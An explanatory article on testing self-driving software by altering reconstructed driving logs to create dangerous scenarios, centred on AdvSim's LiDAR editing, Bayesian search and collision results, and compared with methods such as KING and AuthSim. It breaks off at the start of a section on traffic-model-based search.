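# Generating safety-critical driving scenarios by altering reconstructed driving logs

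## What is a driving log, and why alter one to make it dangerous?

Engineers can test self-driving software in simulation by altering reconstructed driving logs. They take the recording of a real, usually uneventful drive, rebuild it as an editable 3D scene, and change how another road user moved. They then compute what the car's cameras or laser scanners would have recorded in the changed scene, feed that to the software, and check where it would have driven. If the software drives safely, they change the motion again. They aim to find situations in which it crashes or nearly crashes, without endangering anyone on a real road.

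A driving log is a recording of a drive that contains synchronised sensor data, the recording vehicle's positions, and labels for the road users around it. The driving system is the software under test, which takes sensor input and plans a path. The ego vehicle is the car it drives, and an actor is any other road user in the scene. A safety-critical scenario is a scene that leads to a collision or near-collision unless the ego vehicle responds well. For example, a log might show the recording car driving past a van that stays parked at the kerb. In the altered scene, the van pulls out in front of the ego vehicle.

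### Why ordinary logs are not enough

Real driving contains very few moments like that. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of recent logs at the self-driving company Waymo for unusual situations. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. Dangerous moments are rarer still, because the filters also looked for construction zones, animals and furniture on the road, and most such encounters threaten nobody. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) identifies the root cause of the safety problem in self-driving as this scarcity combined with the enormous variety of traffic scenes.

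Driving more doesn't solve this problem. Klischat and Althoff, in *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms*, cite a 2016 RAND Corporation estimate that automated vehicles would have to drive 440 million km to show with 95% confidence that they outperform human drivers. Waymo's search above covered about 10 million km. Chakra (2022), in *Exiting the Simulation*, calls arranging dangerous encounters on public roads prohibitively expensive and dangerous. Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, give the same reason for turning real logs into simulated collisions.

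Unlike a scene invented from scratch, a scene built from a log already has a real street, real traffic and the look of real sensor data, so only the dangerous part needs making up. One recording can also yield several scenarios. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) took 53 ordinary recorded scenes and tried 1,060 times to send another vehicle into the ego vehicle's path. It found a physically feasible path in 979 cases. Filtering the trajectories and the rendered images left 188 finished scenarios.

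### From sensor data to a plan

A driving log is mostly a series of time-stamped measurements. Each training segment that Xu and colleagues released lasts 20 seconds and contains video from eight cameras, which together cover the full circle around the car at ten frames a second. It also includes the car's recent positions, its speed and acceleration, and a coarse route instruction (straight on, left or right). Many logs add data from LiDAR, a scanner that uses laser pulses to measure the distance to nearby surfaces and produces a cloud of 3D points. The labels are the most useful part for editing. A 3D bounding box around a van in every frame records where the van was and how much space it filled, which shows which pixels and laser points belong to it.

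A modular driving system handles this input in stages. Detection finds the van and estimates its position. Forecasting predicts where it will be over the next few seconds. Planning uses those predictions to choose a path for the ego vehicle, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. An end-to-end system replaces the stages with one network that turns sensor data into a driving action or path. Xu and colleagues note that modules are easier to interpret and debug, while end-to-end networks scale better and need fewer hand-made labels for the intermediate steps. Engineers train hybrid systems as a whole, but these systems still output detections and forecasts.

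Errors early in this chain affect the later steps. If the detector places the van a metre too far to the right, or the forecaster predicts that it will stay parked, the planner may work correctly but from wrong information about the street. Chakra attributes many of the fatal accidents involving automated vehicles to failures of perception.

### Making the log editable

To move the van, engineers need a reconstructed scene, which is an editable 3D model built from the log. A computer can use this model to render new sensor data, including views from positions where the recording car never was. Engineers use the labels to separate the actors from the static background, and store each actor as a separate object. The model may consist of meshes (surfaces made of small triangles), a neural field (a network that returns the colour and density at any point in space) or Gaussians (a very large number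 of soft, coloured blobs). Theocharous and colleagues use Gaussians and treat each vehicle as a rigid object. Moving the van then means rendering it along a new path, filling in the kerb it used to cover, and hiding whatever it now blocks.

The log contains only what the sensors recorded. If the recording car passed on the van's left, it has no data for the van's right side, which the van may expose if it swings out across the lane. Theocharous and colleagues discard vehicles that the cameras did not record from enough angles, and run a restoration network over the images of the rest. A sensor artifact is anything left in the simulated data that a real sensor would not have recorded in that situation. An artifact can cause a false failure, which is a failure in simulation that would not occur in the same situation with real sensors and real traffic. Testers hope instead for transfer, which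 is when a simulated failure recurs after someone sets up the same situation with a real vehicle.

### Open loop, closed loop, and what the other cars do

In an open-loop test the driving system plans once, from fixed sensor data, and the tester checks that plan against the actors' motion. Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, gave each system one second of LiDAR data and took from it a plan for the next five seconds. Suppose the input ends just as the van's front wheels leave the kerb. The system plans to carry on at 10 m/s, the van's altered path crosses the lane two seconds later, and the test records a collision. A real car would have replanned many times in those two seconds and might well have braked. So an open-loop collision establishes that the plan was bad at one instant, which is a weaker thing than a crash. (Researchers also use "open-loop" for scoring a plan by its distance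 from what the human driver did in the log. That is a different measurement, and it needs no collision check at all.)

In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle moves as planned, the simulator renders new sensor data from its new position, and the system plans again. This lets the system detect the van late and still stop. It can also fail in ways that wouldn't show up in a single plan, for instance by braking, releasing the brake because the forecast has changed, and braking again too late. Closed-loop testing requires more rendering, and from viewpoints increasingly far from the recorded ones.

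A closed-loop simulation lets the ego vehicle react, but it also needs a rule for how the other actors move. Under log replay, they follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. If it brakes hard for the van, a car that followed it at a comfortable distance in the log will hit it from behind, because neither car braked in the log. With reactive traffic, the actors respond to the ego vehicle, so the following car slows down too. Simulations often mix the two. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) makes one vehicle the adversary and controls the other vehicles with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car ahead. Pedestrians and other non-vehicles replay the log.

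### What every method has to choose

Wang and colleagues divide the generation of safety-critical scenarios into a space of permitted changes, a search algorithm, and a way of evaluating the system under test. A formula published a year later has the same structure. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, describe a scenario $x$ by its static environment, the starting conditions of the moving objects, and their behaviour over time. They then look for

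$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(x)}\left[g(F(x))\right]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is a method for producing scenarios, $\theta$ is its adjustable settings, $F$ is the driving system, and $g$ scores the riskiness of the outcome. The best settings give the riskiest outcomes on average.

An altered log normally keeps the static environment as recorded but changes an actor's starting state or trajectory. Each such change is called a perturbation. For the van, a perturbation might set when it starts moving, how sharply it steers and how fast it accelerates. These values need realistic limits, because a van that jumps sideways at 20 m/s will hit any car, and the collision would be uninformative.

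An adversarial search then repeatedly chooses perturbations to make the driving system perform as badly as possible. In the simplest version, the tester tries random settings and keeps those that produce the worst driving. Better versions use the scores from earlier attempts to choose the next one, which saves a lot of computation when each attempt requires rendering sensor data and running the whole driving system.

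The score can be a plain collision count, but that gives the search nothing to work with until it finds its first crash. A graded measure helps. One common choice is time-to-collision, which for two vehicles in line is the gap between them divided by the speed at which it closes:

$$TTC = \frac{X_L - X_F - l_L}{\dot{X}_F - \dot{X}_L}$$

$X_L$ and $X_F$ are the positions of the leading and following vehicles, the dotted terms are their speeds, and $l_L$ is the leader's length. If the van has pulled out and is moving at 2 m/s, with the ego vehicle 16 m behind it at 10 m/s, the formula gives two seconds. A search can lower this value gradually. But a low value doesn't necessarily mean the situation was hard. Klischat and Althoff point out that a good driver may resolve a critical situation, and that an accident may have been easy for the driver to avoid.

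### Searches before 2021

Klischat and Althoff based their 2019 method on that objection. They scored a scene by its drivable area, the region that the ego vehicle can still reach without colliding. Their search shifts each surrounding vehicle along its lane, changes its starting speed by up to 3 m/s and adds up to 5 m/s² of acceleration or braking. It looks for settings that shrink the drivable area to a chosen fraction of its size on an empty road. To do this, it minimises $\int (A(p,t) - A_{\mathrm{ref}}(t))^2\,dt$ over a three-second scene, where $A$ is the drivable area under settings $p$ and $A_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the target. It uses evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate settings and improve it over many rounds.

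They demonstrated it on two scenes. A hand-made intersection with three other vehicles took 22 minutes. A scene from recorded highway traffic, with 13 other vehicles and so 39 numbers to adjust, took well over three hours. In the finished intersection scene, a car from the left ignores the ego vehicle's right of way, and the ego vehicle must brake hard or swerve. The method tests only planners, because it describes the scene by the exact space each vehicle occupies and uses no sensor data. Some drivable area always remains, so each result is a solvable scenario, one in which at least one feasible ego manoeuvre avoids the collision. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, likewise want scenes that are challenging but still possible to drive through safely.

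Other groups worked in CARLA, a driving simulator that uses a game engine to draw an artificial town. In *Learning to Collide*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to place a cyclist near an intersection. The network chose the cyclist's two coordinates, its heading, and how close the ego vehicle had to come before the cyclist set off. Its reward increased as the cyclist came nearer to the ego vehicle, with 10 points added for a collision and 20 subtracted for starting the cyclist within 3 m of the planned route. It found collisions more efficiently than a grid search or hand-designed scenes. It learned to put the cyclist on the left of the intersection for left turns and on the right for right turns, places that human drivers tend to overlook. But the driver under test was a simple route-follower with a PID controller, a feedback rule that corrects deviations from a target,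 so making it hit a cyclist teaches us little about self-driving cars.

Yasasa Abeysirigoonawardena, Florian Shkurti and Gregory Dudek came closer to a full test in 2019. Their project page, *Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators*, presents designed scenarios as a complement to counting road miles. They tested a camera-based driving system in CARLA and searched with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next attempt. Wang and colleagues count two scenarios with two actors in this work. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) instead estimates how probable a dangerous outcome is in ordinary traffic.

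A test that gives the planner the true positions of other actors leaves out perception delays and occlusion. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², the limit that Klischat and Althoff assumed, so that it needs 10 m to stop. The van swings out and blocks the lane 13 m ahead. A planner that receives the van's true position and motion brakes at once and stops 3 m short. If the same planner instead relies on a detector and forecaster that need half a second to register the van's motion from sensor data, the car covers 5 m at full speed before it brakes, and hits the van at about 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h. Occlusion is a bigger problem, because if the van hides a pedestrian on its far side, a planner with true positions still receives the pedestrian's coordinates, and the test passes.

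A game engine could in principle expose both faults, since it renders the camera image with the pedestrian hidden, but the early searches mostly didn't. The route-follower of 2020 had no perception system. Wang and colleagues object that researchers who did test camera-based systems used only a handful of scenes, and simplified driving models unlike the systems then in development. A missed detection in a rendered town is also rather weak evidence about a real street. *AdvSim* instead started from real logs and re-simulated the LiDAR data after each perturbation, so its search could find a blocked view or a slow detection as well as a bad plan.

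## How does AdvSim search a recorded scene for a failure?

AdvSim runs the same loop 75 times on each recorded scene. In each pass, it proposes a new motion for a vehicle near the ego vehicle, edits the LiDAR data to match, runs the driving system on the edited data and scores the resulting plan. It uses the scores so far to choose the next proposal, and after the last pass it keeps the motion that led to the worst plan. The search treats the driving system as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so AdvSim can test any driving system that takes LiDAR data.

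### Choosing the scenes

Wang and colleagues used their dataset UrbanScenarios, which holds 5,000 driving logs of 25 seconds each from several North American cities. For much of any log, no other vehicle comes near enough to matter, so they first looked for the six seconds with the most interaction. At two-second intervals in each log, they generated 100 possible ego trajectories for every type of manoeuvre, such as keeping or changing lanes. They then calculated the share that would have hit another actor on its recorded path. They ignored collisions with stationary vehicles and with the vehicle directly ahead, which they regarded as false signs of interaction. They used the six-second stretch with the highest share as the scene for that log.

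This left 3,953 scenes for training and 409 for validation. The results below come from the validation scenes. The system receives sensor data from the first second of each scene and has to plan for the other five seconds. Even unaltered, these scenes are harder than average driving because the selection favours moments when many of the ego vehicle's options end in a collision.

### Describing a motion in numbers

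To keep the altered motions realistic, AdvSim uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel and could travel only where they roll. At each time step $t$, the perturbed actor has the state

$$s_t = \{x_t, y_t, \theta_t, v_t, \kappa_t, a_t\}$$

Here $(x, y)$ is the position of its centre, $\theta$ its heading, $v$ its forward speed, $\kappa$ the curvature of its path and $a$ its acceleration. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius, so 0.02 m⁻¹ means a circle with a radius of 50 m. Cao, in supplementary material for later work on adversarial driving, writes out how one state leads to the next over a time step $\Delta t$:

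$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_t\kappa_t\,\Delta t$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t\cos\theta_t\,\Delta t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + v_t\sin\theta_t\,\Delta t$$

AdvSim perturbs the rate at which the curvature changes, $\dot\kappa$, instead of the curvature itself, so the steering turns gradually. It can also change the actor's starting position, heading and speed, which together make up $\Delta s_0$. The full perturbation is

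$$\delta = \{\Delta s_0, (a_0, \dot\kappa_0), \dots, (a_{T-1}, \dot\kappa_{T-1})\}$$

The conference paper mentions only "set bounds" on these numbers, and its supplement lists them:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Curvature | ±0.2 m⁻¹ |
| Change of curvature | 0.05 m⁻¹ per unit of time |
| Acceleration | ±2 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | ±3 m/s² |
| Shift in starting position, $x$ and $y$ | ±5 m each |
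| Change in starting speed | ±5 m/s |
| Change in starting heading | ±45° |

An actor that drives at a steady 10 m/s in the log covers 50 m in five seconds. If it instead brakes at 2 m/s², it stops after five seconds and $v^2/2a = 100/4 = 25$ m, which is 25 m short of its position in the log. This is gentle braking (Klischat and Althoff allowed up to 5 m/s²). The effect can be larger if the search also changes the starting state. With a starting speed 5 m/s lower, the same braking stops the actor after 2.5 seconds and 6.25 m.

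On a bend, an actor's lateral acceleration is $v^2\kappa$. At ordinary speeds, the 3 m/s² limit on this acceleration restricts turning much more than the 0.2 m⁻¹ limit on curvature. At 10 m/s, a curvature of 0.02 m⁻¹ gives $100 \times 0.02 = 2$ m/s², which is within the limit. A curvature of 0.03 m⁻¹ reaches the limit, so at that speed the actor can't turn more tightly than a radius of about 33 m. The actor can use the maximum curvature, which is a 5 m radius, only below about 3.9 m/s (14 km/h).

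### Discarding implausible motions

These limits don't stop an actor from driving through a wall or another car. Before the search begins, AdvSim samples 200,000 random trajectories for the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle. It discards any that leave the road, hit another actor, or hit the ego vehicle on the path the human driver took in the log. If at least 100 trajectories remain, AdvSim perturbs that vehicle. Otherwise, it tries the next closest vehicle.

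The search then proposes values for $\delta$. AdvSim uses the bicycle model to turn each proposal into a trajectory, then replaces it with the closest trajectory in the surviving set, measured by straight-line (L2) distance. AdvSim therefore tests the driving system only against trajectories that passed the checks.

The check against the recorded ego path rules out some obvious ways to cause a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle was 20 m behind the braking actor from the example above, and its human driver kept a constant 10 m/s. After $t$ seconds of braking at 2 m/s², the actor is $t^2$ metres behind its recorded position, so the gap closes after $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ seconds and AdvSim discards the motion. It would keep the same braking if the human driver had also slowed down, or had turned off before the gap closed.

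The other actors keep to their recorded paths, so a driving system that planned exactly the human's path would not collide in any AdvSim scene. Each scene is therefore solvable, and Wang and colleagues also use the human's path as the correct answer when they retrain a system on the generated scenes. But the guarantee that a scene is solvable is fairly weak, because the human driver chose the path while the traffic was moving differently. A careful driver who saw the altered vehicle approaching might reasonably brake or swerve.

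### Editing the LiDAR data

Once AdvSim moves an actor, the actor's old laser points are in the wrong place and it hides a different part of the background. AdvSim gets the replacement points from an existing simulator, *LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which was built from the recordings of a self-driving fleet. To model the static background, *LiDARsim* combines an average of three drives past the same place, removes everything that moved, and turns the remaining points into a surface of small discs.

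Each vehicle model combines the laser points recorded inside that vehicle's labelled box over 25 seconds. Cars are roughly symmetrical, so the recorded side is mirrored to fill in the missing one. The bank of models holds more than 25,000 vehicles but no pedestrians or cyclists, which change shape as they move. AdvSim likewise perturbs only vehicles.

To simulate a scanner sweep, the program sends virtual rays and records the first surface each one hits. A real scanner gets no return from some of its pulses, such as when a pulse passes through a window or a surface reflects too little light. Manivasagam and colleagues found that real sweeps had about 10% fewer points than sweeps simulated from geometry alone, and trained a neural network to predict which rays return nothing.

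AdvSim re-simulates only the parts of the sweep that the perturbation affects and keeps the real points elsewhere. It does this with range images. A range image is a grid with one cell for each laser ray, and each cell stores the distance at which that ray hit something. The editing has two steps:

1. AdvSim deletes the points inside the actor's old bounding box, which leaves a hole in the range image. It renders the static background from the same scanner position, and takes the smaller of the real and simulated distances in each cell. Empty cells take the simulated background.
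2. AdvSim renders the actor at its new position and again takes the smaller distance in each cell. Where the actor is now the nearest object, its points replace the real points behind it.

In this example, AdvSim moves the van from the kerb, where it was parked in front of a wall, into the lane, 15 m from the scanner. A ray that hit the van at 12 m in the log now reaches the simulated wall at 30 m. A second ray hit a pedestrian at 20 m in the log, but the van now blocks it at 15 m, so the pedestrian's points disappear. A third ray hit a parked car at 10 m. The car is closer than the van, so the real point stays and the car hides part of the van.

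AdvSim's search can find failures that depend on a blocked view. In one published example, AdvSim changed the motion of a bus, and the ego vehicle's planned path then collided with a pedestrian crossing nearby. In another, the planned path collided with two pedestrians at a crossroads who were missing from the driving system's sensor view. AdvSim had not altered the pedestrians' movements in either scene.

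The editing must also be fast because every proposal needs new sensor data. The scanner stays on its recorded path during the one second of input, so AdvSim can render the background once and reuse it. This shortcut works only in an open-loop test.

### Scoring the plan

The driving system takes the edited data $x_{adv}$ and produces a plan $\tau_0^*$. AdvSim scores the plan with a loss that has three parts, where a higher value means worse driving:

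$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \ell_{IL}(\tau_h, \tau_0^*) + \sum_t \ell^t_{col}(x_{adv}, \tau_0^*) + \sum_t c^t(x_{adv}, \tau_0^*)$$

The imitation term $\ell_{IL}$ measures how far the plan strays from the human driver's recorded path $\tau_h$. The collision term $\ell_{col}$ adds up the cost of collisions with any actor over the five seconds. The last term, $c$, penalises lane violations, hard acceleration and jerk, which is a rapid change in acceleration. (The conference version prints a minimum over all plans in front of the sum. Read literally, that would score the least bad plan available, whereas the published algorithm scores the plan that the system actually produced.)

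Wang and colleagues tested each term by attacking P3, an end-to-end system that predicts which parts of the street other road users will occupy. P3's plans collided in 8.5% of the unaltered scenes. These are the rates after a search with each version of the loss:

| Terms in the loss | P3 collision rate within 5 s |
|---|---|
| Lane and comfort only | 9.0% |
| Imitation only | 14.8% |
| Collision only | 30.6% |
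| Collision, lane and comfort | 30.6% |
| All three | 29.5% |
| Imitation and collision | 32.0% |

The collision term contributes most to finding failures. Adding the imitation term helps slightly, perhaps because the recorded path is known to be collision-free, so any plan that hits something must first leave it. Wang and colleagues left the third term out of their main experiments, so the main results provide little evidence about traffic violations or uncomfortable driving.

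A search that tried to bring another vehicle as close as possible to the ego vehicle reached only 13.5%, possibly in part because that objective does not reward pushing the ego vehicle into a third road user. A search that maximised P3's training loss reached 18.3%.

### Choosing the next attempt

One attempt takes about three seconds of GPU time, so the search can't afford to try thousands of motions per scene. AdvSim's main search method is Bayesian optimisation, with a Gaussian process as the statistical model. For any untried perturbation, the model gives a predicted loss $\mu(\delta)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(\delta)$, which is larger for perturbations unlike those already tried. The first 20 of the 75 queries supply the initial data. For each of the other 55, AdvSim picks the perturbation with the highest value of

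$$\mu(\delta) + \beta\,\sigma(\delta), \qquad \beta = 3$$

Suppose the model predicts a loss of 5 with an uncertainty of 0.5 for one perturbation, and a loss of 3 with an uncertainty of 1.5 for another. Adding three times the uncertainty to each predicted loss gives values of 6.5 and 7.5, so AdvSim tries the second perturbation. Its predicted loss is lower, but its greater uncertainty gives it the higher value. As the uncertainties shrink, the search concentrates on perturbations with a high predicted loss.

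Wang and colleagues compared this method with four other black-box searches in tests on P3. A genetic algorithm kept 32 candidate motions and, over 50 generations, combined and mutated those with the highest loss. NES and Bandit-TD used small trial changes to estimate which direction would raise the loss, then moved that way. Bandit-TD also reused its estimates from earlier steps. The method listed as random search changed one randomly chosen number at a time and reversed the change if the loss didn't rise.

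| Search | Queries | GPU hours | P3 collision rate within 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 0.06 | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 1.33 | 23.3% |
| NES | 400 | 0.33 | 19.1% |
| Random search | 100 | 0.08 | 14.7% |
| Bandit-TD | 100 | 0.08 | 14.6% |

Bayesian optimisation found more collisions than the genetic algorithm with about a twentieth of the queries. Its collision rate is 28.5% in this comparison but 32.0% in the paper's main results, although the other driving measures are identical. It ranks first with either figure.

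Wang and colleagues say it succeeds because there are few values to adjust and because the loss doesn't change smoothly, which makes search directions hard to estimate. AdvSim's procedure probably makes the loss less smooth, because it replaces every proposal with the nearest surviving trajectory. A small change in $\delta$ therefore often has no effect until it is large enough to select a different trajectory.

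The comparison is limited because the methods had different budgets, and each ran with one group of settings against one driving system. With 409 scenes, a rate near 28% has a sampling margin of about four percentage points either way. The table also lacks the simplest baseline, drawing 75 of the surviving trajectories at random and keeping the worst. Without it, it is unclear how much of the result comes from the statistical model and how much from trying 75 plausible motions in a busy scene.

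### What the search found

Wang and colleagues attacked three other driving systems besides P3. IL (imitation learning) predicts the ego vehicle's future positions directly from LiDAR and map data. NMP (Neural Motion Planner) is an end-to-end system that estimates how costly it would be to drive through each part of the street, and also outputs detections and forecasts. PLT is a modular system whose planner combines several hand-designed safety costs with learned weights. AdvSim perturbed one vehicle per scene and used Bayesian optimisation. The table gives the share of scenes in which the plan led to a collision:

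| System | Unaltered, within 3 s | Altered, within 3 s | Unaltered, within 5 s | Altered, within 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 5.7% | 8.9% | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | 2.6% | 14.2% | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | 1.3% | 5.5% | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| Mean | 2.6% | 8.1% | 13.9% | 32.8% |

The five-second mean of 32.8% is 2.4 times the original rate of 13.9%, or 136% more, though the paper describes it as "over 200% more". The paper also reports more than 4,000 generated scenarios, which seems to count every altered scene, since the training and validation scenes total 4,362. About two-thirds of the altered validation scenes caused no collision. In some of those, P3 changed lanes smoothly to pass the perturbed bus, or pulled over when another vehicle occupied its lane.

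The unaltered scenes already produced many collisions, even though the human driver got through them safely, so some of the collisions in altered scenes may have nothing to do with the alteration. The paper doesn't report how many of the colliding scenes had been collision-free before, but subtracting the original collision rate from the altered one gives a minimum. For P3, at least 23.5 of the 32.0 percentage points must be new, or nearly three-quarters. For IL, the minimum is 4.8 of 25.2 points, less than a fifth, so the search may have revealed little about that system.

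Most of the collisions also happen late, after a real car would have replanned. Collisions between the third and fifth seconds account for 28.1 of P3's 32.0 points.

A vehicle might also drive normally during the one second of input and swerve two seconds later, so no detector could find evidence of the swerve in the input data. Log replay can add rear-end collisions, as in one published scene where P3 changed lanes to avoid a reversing bus and a vehicle behind ran into P3.

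Perception and forecasting also got worse. Average precision, a combined measure of missed vehicles and false detections, fell from 81.7% to 72.7% for NMP and from 83.5% to 75.2% for PLT. The average error in forecasting vehicles' positions five seconds ahead rose from 2.80 m to 3.21 m for NMP and from 3.32 m to 3.75 m for PLT.

PLT's collision rate nevertheless rose by 19.5 points, less than NMP's 27.7-point rise. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to the hand-designed costs in PLT's planner. That is plausible, but the two systems differ in other ways, and they don't trace individual collisions to a missed detection, a bad forecast or a poor plan.

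The editing itself may also contribute to the decline, because the unaltered scenes contain only real laser points, whereas the altered ones mix real and simulated points. Wang and colleagues report no control in which they replaced a vehicle with a simulated version in the same recorded position. Such a test would show how much of the decline comes from the editing and how much from the new motion. They also didn't recreate any of the scenes with a real vehicle, so the results don't show how often these failures would happen on a road.

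Perturbing more vehicles at once didn't reliably cause more collisions. P3's collision rate was 32.0% with one perturbed vehicle and 33.5% with two, then fell to 30.6%, 28.4% and 26.9% with three, four and five. Wang and colleagues sampled a limited number of trajectories for each vehicle, and suggest that this made plausible combinations harder to find as more vehicles were perturbed. The scenes still got harder in other ways. Going from one perturbed vehicle to five raised the average lateral acceleration of P3's plans from 3.18 to 4.62 m/s² and lowered its score for predicting occupied areas five seconds ahead from 45.9% to 30.5%.

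### Trying the same scenes on other systems

A scene that causes a failure only in the system it was built to attack may depend on a quirk of that system, so Wang and colleagues ran each set of altered scenes on all four systems. The table below shows collision rates within five seconds. Each row after the first gives the system that AdvSim attacked to find the scenes, and each column gives the system tested on them.

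| Scenes | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Found against IL | 25.2% | 17.1% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Found against NMP | 24.9% | 42.2% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Found against PLT | 21.2% | 21.5% | 31.6% | 13.1% |
| Found against P3 | 26.4% | 24.2% | 22.2% | 32.0% |

Much of the effect disappears when a different system drives the altered scene. Scenes found against NMP raise its own collision rate by 27.7 points, but PLT's by only 2.4. Scenes found against IL are slightly easier for PLT and P3 than the unaltered recordings. Scenes found against P3 transfer best, raising the other three systems' collision rates by an average of 8.6 points, compared with about 4 points for scenes found against NMP or PLT.

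Wang and colleagues connect this to P3's robustness, since P3 had the lowest collision rate in unaltered scenes. A search may have to create a more serious hazard to make a more robust system fail. Shared design could also contribute, because P3's scenes had the largest effect on PLT, whose detection and forecasting use the same backbone network as P3.

The scenes AdvSim found by attacking P3 also caused more collisions for IL than the scenes it found by attacking IL directly (26.4% compared with 25.2%). The gap is small, but it means that the 75 queries against IL missed some failures. A low collision rate after an AdvSim search therefore doesn't establish that a system is safe in those scenes.

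In *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues reimplemented AdvSim's bicycle model and Bayesian search for closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator and compared it with three other ways of generating dangerous scenes. AdvSim's method caused collisions in 62% of cases, and the cyclist-placing method from *Learning to Collide*, adapted to the same situations, caused them in 49%. A grid search over hand-written rules reached 67%, and a method that searched for trajectories under explicit driving constraints reached 73%.

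Xu and colleagues then kept the scenes that made at least two of four driving agents crash, which were 73% of the AdvSim scenes and 86% of the rule-based ones. These agents were much simpler than the systems in the original study. Their basic input was four numbers, such as the car's speed and whether a vehicle was ahead, and the scenes came from templates, so the comparison tests AdvSim's search without its LiDAR editing or real logs.

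In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) also worked in CARLA and found that black-box searches did not reliably cause collisions once the ego vehicle could react. Like AdvSim, they described a motion as a series of steering and acceleration values, but they calculated directly how changing each value would affect the distance between the vehicles. They report a 20% higher success rate than black-box search.

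## How else can a dangerous motion be chosen?

AdvSim's search gets only one number from each attempt, which doesn't show which part of the motion to change. Its limits on speed and steering also allow many motions that no ordinary driver would make. Later methods address one or both problems. Some calculate how to change the motion, and some use recorded traffic to estimate what drivers tend to do. Most produce only trajectories, so they test how a system plans and reacts but not how it handles realistic sensor data.

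### Calculating which way to change the motion

KING, by Hanselmann and colleagues, describes a motion with steering and acceleration values, as AdvSim does, but adjusts them using gradients. The gradient shows how much a small increase in each value would raise or lower the score. For example, if the van accelerates 0.1 m/s² harder for two seconds, it ends up 0.2 m further along, and the program can calculate whether that brings it closer to the ego vehicle. The program does this for all 160 values in a 20-second motion, adjusts them together and runs the scene again.

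KING minimises a cost with three parts:

$$\mathcal{C} = \phi^{ego}_{col} + \lambda\,\phi^{adv}_{col} + \gamma\,\phi^{adv}_{dev}$$

The first part is the average distance between the ego vehicle and its closest adversary. The others penalise adversaries that come too close to each other or leave the road, with weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$.

Moving the van changes its distance from the ego vehicle directly, and also indirectly, because the ego vehicle reacts. Including that reaction in the gradient requires differentiating the driving system and the simulator's renderer, which is often impossible. KING leaves the reaction out of the gradient, so it doesn't need access to the driving system's internals. It still runs the driving system after every adjustment, so the next adjustment takes into account what the ego vehicle did.

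Hanselmann and colleagues compared the searches on AIM-BEV, a planner that receives a perfect overhead picture of the road and the vehicles. They tested 80 routes in CARLA, each with one, two and four adversaries, and allowed 180 seconds of computation per route.

| Search | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|
| KING | 82.5% |
| KING, with the ego vehicle's reaction in the gradient | 75.8% |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm | 68.3% |
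| Random search | 66.7% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.0% |
| Bandit-TD | 29.6% |

The full gradient did worse because each step took 3.27 seconds instead of 1.90, which left time for fewer steps. Bayesian optimisation, AdvSim's main method, did no better than random search here, perhaps because there were so many values to adjust.

KING also caused collisions in about 80% of the four-adversary scenes for TransFuser, which drives from camera and LiDAR data. For both systems, a rule-based driver with perfect information failed to get through about 20% of the scenes safely. KING's objective keeps adversaries on the road and apart from each other, but doesn't measure whether a person would drive that way. The scenes came from CARLA's simulated traffic, not from driving logs.

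### Leaving room to react

A search that only minimises distance may simply drive the van into the ego vehicle's side. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, designed a score that favours cutting in where a quick response could still prevent the crash. They start from the gap at which the ego vehicle can no longer stop in time, even if it brakes at once. Their formula for this danger distance simplifies to

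$$d_{danger} = \frac{(v_{ego} - v_{van})^2}{2a}$$

where $a$ is the hardest braking available, 4 m/s² in their tests. If the ego vehicle travels at 10 m/s and the van at 2 m/s, the danger distance is 8 m. Allowing for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, during which the ego vehicle may still be accelerating, raises the distance to about 11.7 m. AuthSim favours a van that enters the lane between those two distances.

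AuthSim uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error at earning a reward. Its adversary trained for 20,000 episodes on a simulated three-lane highway, using only positions and speeds. It caused 287 collisions in 1,000 test scenarios, and the ego vehicle ran into the other vehicle in 270 of those collisions. An adversary trained with time-to-collision as its reward caused 290 collisions, and the ego vehicle ran into the other vehicle in 222 of them.

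AuthSim's adversaries also cut in further ahead, at 7.22 m on average compared with 4.63 m. The average time from crossing the lane line to the collision rose from 0.49 to 0.75 seconds. But covering 7.22 m in 0.75 seconds requires a closing speed of nearly 10 m/s, and AuthSim's own danger distance at that speed is more than 11 m. The typical cut-in that ended in a crash therefore probably still left too little room to stop.

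### Searching within a model of ordinary traffic

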